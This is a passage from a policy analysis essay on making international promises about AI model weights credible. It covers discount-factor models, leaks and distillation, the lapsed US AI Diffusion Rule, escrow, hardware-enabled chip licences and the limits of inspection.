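The left side is today's value of all the concessions the supplier would lose. If b is 10, this value is 90 for the patient supplier, whose discount factor is 0.9, but only about 11.7 for the insecure leader, whose discount factor is 0.54.

Insecurity in office therefore weakens a promise about weights more than it weakened the promise in the original game. The same drop in the discount factor reduces the largest gain the promise can withstand by 87 percent, whereas in the original game it reduced the largest yearly sale by 40 percent, from 9 to 5.4. The effect is larger because a leader who releases weights collects the whole gain while still in office, while one who resumes aircraft sales leaves many of the gains to a successor.

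On the other hand, the counterpart's threat to stop its concession is more credible with weights than with aircraft. After a breach over aircraft, both governments may want to restore the old bargain. Once the recipient has the weights, the counterpart gains nothing by continuing its concession, at least until the supplier trains a better model.

G falls as the weights age. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, a recipient that waits four months can get something comparable for free, so it should pay only for the head start.

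Suppose the supplier could earn 30 for each year of head start it gives the recipient. A four-month head start makes G about 10, which is low enough for even the insecure leader to keep the promise. A one-year head start makes G 30, and the insecure leader would break the promise. The patient supplier would keep it unless the head start exceeded three years.

But ageing also makes the concession less valuable, because the counterpart gets only four months of denial. That gap is an average, so the lead in one dangerous skill could be much longer, and a recipient might do lasting harm within four months. The gap would widen if the companies that publish their models stopped doing so. The supplier also faces a new temptation to break its promise every few months, with each new model.

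### Leaks, theft and imitation

In the model, the government decides whether to release the weights, but in practice private companies train and hold most of the valuable ones. A government can stop an aircraft maker from exporting a fighter by refusing a licence, but a developer can publish weights in an afternoon, and an employee can copy them without the developer's knowledge.

Foreign intelligence services can also steal model weights. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that capable states may succeed despite strict security, and point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Isolating the computers from outside networks and watching staff closely would help, but these measures are costly and could drive away the best researchers.

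A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It can put a large number of questions to the model through an ordinary account and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The copy is usually less capable than the original, but it gives the rival part of what the weights would have provided, even though the supplier has kept its promise to withhold them.

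These risks also weaken the supplier's incentive to keep the promise, because a leak may soon end the bargain anyway. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the weights leak, and the counterpart ends the bargain after any leak, the patient supplier's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The largest gain it will refuse drops from 90 to about 26.

The counterpart could agree to excuse leaks that were not the government's fault. But then a government that wanted to help an ally could let the ally take the weights and then claim they were stolen. The counterpart may never be able to prove otherwise.

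A government could avoid part of this problem by promising only what it controls. It might agree to refuse certain licences, set security standards for developers and prosecute people who violate them. The other side would get a weaker assurance but could more easily check whether the government had kept its word.

### American law on exporting weights

In January 2025, the United States adopted a control of this kind, the AI Diffusion Rule, although it was not part of a bargain. The rule covered the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A model is closed-weight if its developer has not published the weights. An adjustable threshold for the computing power used in training determined which models counted as advanced.

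Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere. Companies from listed partner countries could have received them without a licence if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards and was outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, including modified versions.

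In the text of the rule, BIS (2025) told cloud companies to be careful when helping to train a covered model for a customer from outside the partner countries. Because of the weights' "digital nature", it saw a "substantial risk" that the customer would send them abroad without a licence. Cloud companies were supposed to ask about the customer's plans before the model existed. This was a sensible time to intervene, because training a large model takes far more chips than sending the finished file.

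The rule applied only to closed weights. A developer would have needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed that announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO said the original rule was still legally in effect. It also said the announcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress, although the department had argued that the announcement was only an early step towards repeal.

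A counterpart would have little reason to pay for a restriction that an agency can suspend with a press release.

Holland & Knight report that on 19 November 2026 BIS deleted both the control on weights and the provision on weights trained abroad. The United States no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights. The new rule on remote access reaches some models indirectly. An exporter needs a licence for chips if it has reason to know that the data centre will serve a non-Chinese customer that trains advanced models for a Chinese company or provides such models to one. But the controlled item is still the chip, so the rule would not stop a company from sending abroad a model it had already trained at home.

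After the May 2025 announcement, the law firm Jenner & Block suggested in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new AI export restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade negotiations. The United States has used its chip controls this way, but it has no comparable rule on weights to relax. It would have to write one first, or promise a counterpart that it would write one.

### Tying hands and removing the option

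A supplier can make a promise more credible by making a breach more damaging to itself or by making a breach impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines both approaches, but for promises about using powerful AI rather than transferring it. It asks how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not go to war to prevent that lead. Promises about use and promises about transfer share a difficulty, which is that a government has to make them before it is most tempted to break them.

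Patell and Guest use the term "tying hands" for measures, such as a public promise, that penalize a government only if it breaks its word. In their model, the penalty deters an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the government's gain from breaking its word. They doubt that the penalty for breaking a public promise is that large. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefits, and a country with overwhelming power may no longer care what other states think of it.

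The doubt about voters applies equally to transfers, but the other doubt applies much less, because a state that sells weights to an ally still needs trading partners and will want to make other bargains. Reputation should therefore protect a promise about transfers somewhat better than it protects the promises in Patell and Guest's paper.

In their model, a state can't reassure a rival by spending money in advance, because an aggressive government would gladly pay the same amount to win trust and then exploit it. By this logic, G42's decision to scrap its Huawei equipment is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has all the chips it wants. But scrapping the equipment did make G42 more dependent on American replacements, which changes its incentives for as long as it needs more of them.

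Patell and Guest also criticise standard models of such signals for assuming that a government's aims stay the same, when new people take office and existing officials change their minds. They suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force, but they think no single measure is enough. The equivalent for transfers would be a law requiring Congress to approve the release of certain weights. A later Congress could repeal it, though not as quickly as the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

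A "foreclosure guarantee" removes the option altogether. The United States did this for one group of aircraft when it bought Moldova's MiG-29s. It could not do the same with model weights unless it was sure it had obtained and deleted every copy.

A supplier could instead make sure the weights it shares are not dangerous. It might train a model to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest note that someone with the weights can cheaply undo such training. Removing the dangerous ability would be safer. Even then, a model that is good at general research might help its owner develop the missing ability or build a successor without the restriction. Guaranteeing that shared weights are not dangerous would also require control over AI behaviour that developers do not yet have.

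### Hosted access, staged delivery and expiry dates

The most practical way to share a model without giving up control is to keep the weights at home and let the ally use the model over the internet. Developers of closed models already sell access this way. This resembles Russia's sale of finished rocket engines to India without the technology to make them, except that the supplier can also stop the service at any time. The ally could still use the model's outputs to train its own model, which is called distillation, and an ally that fears being cut off in a crisis may insist on having its own copy of the weights.

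Hosted access also lets the supplier deliver in stages, offering each new model only if the recipient has complied with the conditions on the last one. The Gulf chip deals already work roughly like this. If the supplier hands over the weights, it can withhold only the models it has not yet delivered. The risk of losing those models may still be a strong incentive to comply when a model is out of date within months, because the recipient will soon want the next one.

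Expiry dates are equally well established, as the trade truce shows. They suit weights because the supplier's gain from releasing them can shrink along with what the counterpart still has to offer. Suppose a head start is worth 3 a month and the supplier's lead will last four months. Releasing the weights would bring the supplier 12 at the beginning, 9 a month later and so on down to 3. If the counterpart pays slightly more than 3 at the end of each month, after checking for a breach, its remaining payments always exceed what the supplier could gain by releasing the weights. If it paid at the beginning of each month, the supplier could take the last payment and then release them.

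Patell and Guest make the related point that a rival only has to believe a promise of restraint will last until its own position has improved, for example because it has caught up. But nobody knows in advance how long a lead will last. If the model stays ahead longer than expected, the promise will expire while the weights are still valuable, and the counterpart will have to offer something again to renew it.

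### Licences enforced in the chip

The November 2026 rule on remote access still applies to chips after delivery, and exporters must warn buyers of this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the chips keep working if the owner ignores the rule. The United States can then only penalise the company, and only after discovering the violation.

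A chip with a built-in digital licence would run only while the licence was valid. The supplier or an agreed third party would renew the licence every few weeks or months. If the buyer broke its promise, they would let it lapse and the chip would stop.

This would largely solve the problem of the last delivery in the Gulf example, where a recipient with five batches of chips could gain up to 15 by cheating and had no further deliveries to lose. Each batch was worth 10 more than its price over five years, or 2 a year. The five batches have 15 years of use left between them, so a recipient that lost them all would give up about 30, plus the money it had already paid. It would do better to comply, provided the supplier discovered cheating quickly.

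Governments have locked weapons before. Patell and Guest mention permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. These links restrain individual officers but not the state that holds the codes. A lock on exported chips would have to restrain a foreign owner who physically holds the chips and has plenty of time to break the lock.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that companies already use some of the security components these guarantees need, mostly for commercial purposes. Commercial designs generally assume less capable attackers, and chipmakers sacrifice security testing to release new products quickly. The guarantees would also not cover the millions of chips already in use.

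The buyer's objection may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Whoever controls the permits could shut down a country's data centres during an unrelated dispute, or demand new concessions for each renewal. China summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 even though the chip has no such permit system. A neutral body could issue the permits under fixed rules, but both sides would have to trust it and the hardware.

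### Hardware that verifies use

Aarne and Petrie describe a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A separate security processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could produce checkable statements about what the chip had done, or prevent the chip from breaking agreed rules. A Gulf data centre could then show, for example, that it had not trained a large model for a forbidden customer, without handing over its records.

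Rival governments would first have to trust the security processor's design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A government might fear a similar hidden weakness in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from several countries review an existing design or develop a new one together, and justify every choice to each other.

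If the governments trust each other too little for that, each bloc could make its own security processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and shut down if their outputs differed. A government could rely on the device as long as its own bloc's processor was sound. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the security hardware might add 10 percent to the cost of a chip instead of 5, which they consider bearable. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, and placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible.

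A factory could defeat a good design by secretly altering it, so Aarne and Petrie propose testing every security processor independently and examining about one in a thousand finished devices in great detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the detailed checks would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 3,000, the chance would be about 95 percent.

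These odds are useful against a state that wants to train a large forbidden model, since it would need many altered chips. They are much less useful for protecting weights. Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might extract a powerful model by compromising a single device, and the detailed checks would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of selecting it. Hardware verification therefore looks more promising for bargains about how a recipient uses chips than for those that depend on keeping weights secret.

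The technology is not ready for either purpose. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take "several years" to develop. An agreement would also need a register of chip factories and data centres, so that no one could build a secret cluster from ordinary chips. It would rely on national intelligence agencies to look for cheating.

### Escrow and automatic penalties

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds something valuable that a state will lose if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest treat this as one of the more promising ways to raise the penalty for a breach, because it does not depend on voters or other states' goodwill. Companies routinely use escrow, but no government has an established practice of using it to guarantee restraint in AI.

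Suppose a supplier of weights places an asset worth R in escrow and forfeits it when the counterpart discovers a breach a year later. In the one-time model, the supplier keeps its promise if

d·b/(1 − d) + d·R ≥ G

With a one-year lead, G was 30, and the insecure leader broke the promise. An escrow of about 34 would prevent this if the leader cared as much about the state's assets as about the proceeds of the release. Escrow also gives the promise some protection against a change of government, because a successor who broke it would lose the same asset.

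Deciding when to return the asset is difficult. If the agreement sets a date, the supplier can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest that a state put in escrow something it can keep using, such as AI chips in a country it has little control over. The state would run the chips remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. Microsoft's data centres in the UAE show that an American company will keep valuable chips under a foreign government's jurisdiction, though the UAE would hardly be a neutral host for a bargain about its own access to AI.

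The parties would also have to agree on the amount. Patell and Guest warn that AI could make a country so rich that a sum that looks enormous today would no longer matter to it. They also worry that a very powerful state could take its assets back by force, although this would be harder if the host could destroy the chips at once. Force seems a smaller danger in a bargain about transfers, where the supplier need not be nearly as powerful.

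An agreement can impose a penalty without holding any assets. Under the UN Security Council resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to continue Iran's relief. Because the sanctions would return by default, a permanent member could not block them with a veto. Patell and Guest discuss building such penalties into machinery, such as a switch that would cut power to military data centres if sensors detected that their owner had attacked first. They present this as speculative, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

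For weights, restoring a tariff or sanction would be easier to arrange and less dangerous. But the would-be recipient has not agreed to the restriction and would like it to fail. If a leak automatically ended the bargain, the would-be recipient could end it by stealing the weights.

### Inspection and the exposure of secrets

Every penalty depends on someone finding the breach. Limited third-party inspection of chips already exists. BIS (2026) requires independent tests before a chip goes to China, and these can confirm that the exporter is sending the permitted model. The buyer must also show that it has adequate security procedures, but the tests do not show what the buyer does with the chip afterwards.

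Inspecting for transfers of weights would be much harder. Patell and Guest point out that a country can show inspectors the AI systems they know about, but will struggle to prove that it has no others. A supplier would likewise have to prove that no unknown copy of its weights existed. Inspectors could look at network records, lists of employees with access and the layout of the security systems, but all of these would also help a spy steal the weights.

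Coe and Vaynman argue that a state may reject arms control inspections that would expose too much, even if it intends to comply, and their argument applies strongly here. Katzke and Futerman combine it with work by Vaynman and Volpe on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspections are most likely to be acceptable when outsiders can easily distinguish the two uses and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. General AI models meet neither condition, because the same weights can help a hospital and an army, and inspectors who followed them everywhere would learn a great deal about both.

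Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about an agreement not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They expect such a project to need huge data centres that other countries could see from outside. They also argue that verification need not be perfect, because each state would prefer mutual restraint to a dangerous race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is at least one-in-nine likely to do the same.

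This reasoning applies to transfers only if the supplier would also regret a release. The United States would probably not want to give its most capable models to a rival, so it would give up little by promising not to, and would need little inspection to keep its word. But if a supplier promises not to share model weights with a close ally, it may prefer to release them even when it is certain that its counterpart is keeping its side, and then only a penalty after discovery can deter it.

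Hardware verification could reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy by reporting only whether a chip had followed the rules. But under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, cameras and representatives of each major bloc would watch the factories that make the security hardware. A government that refused to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would have to let them into those factories instead.
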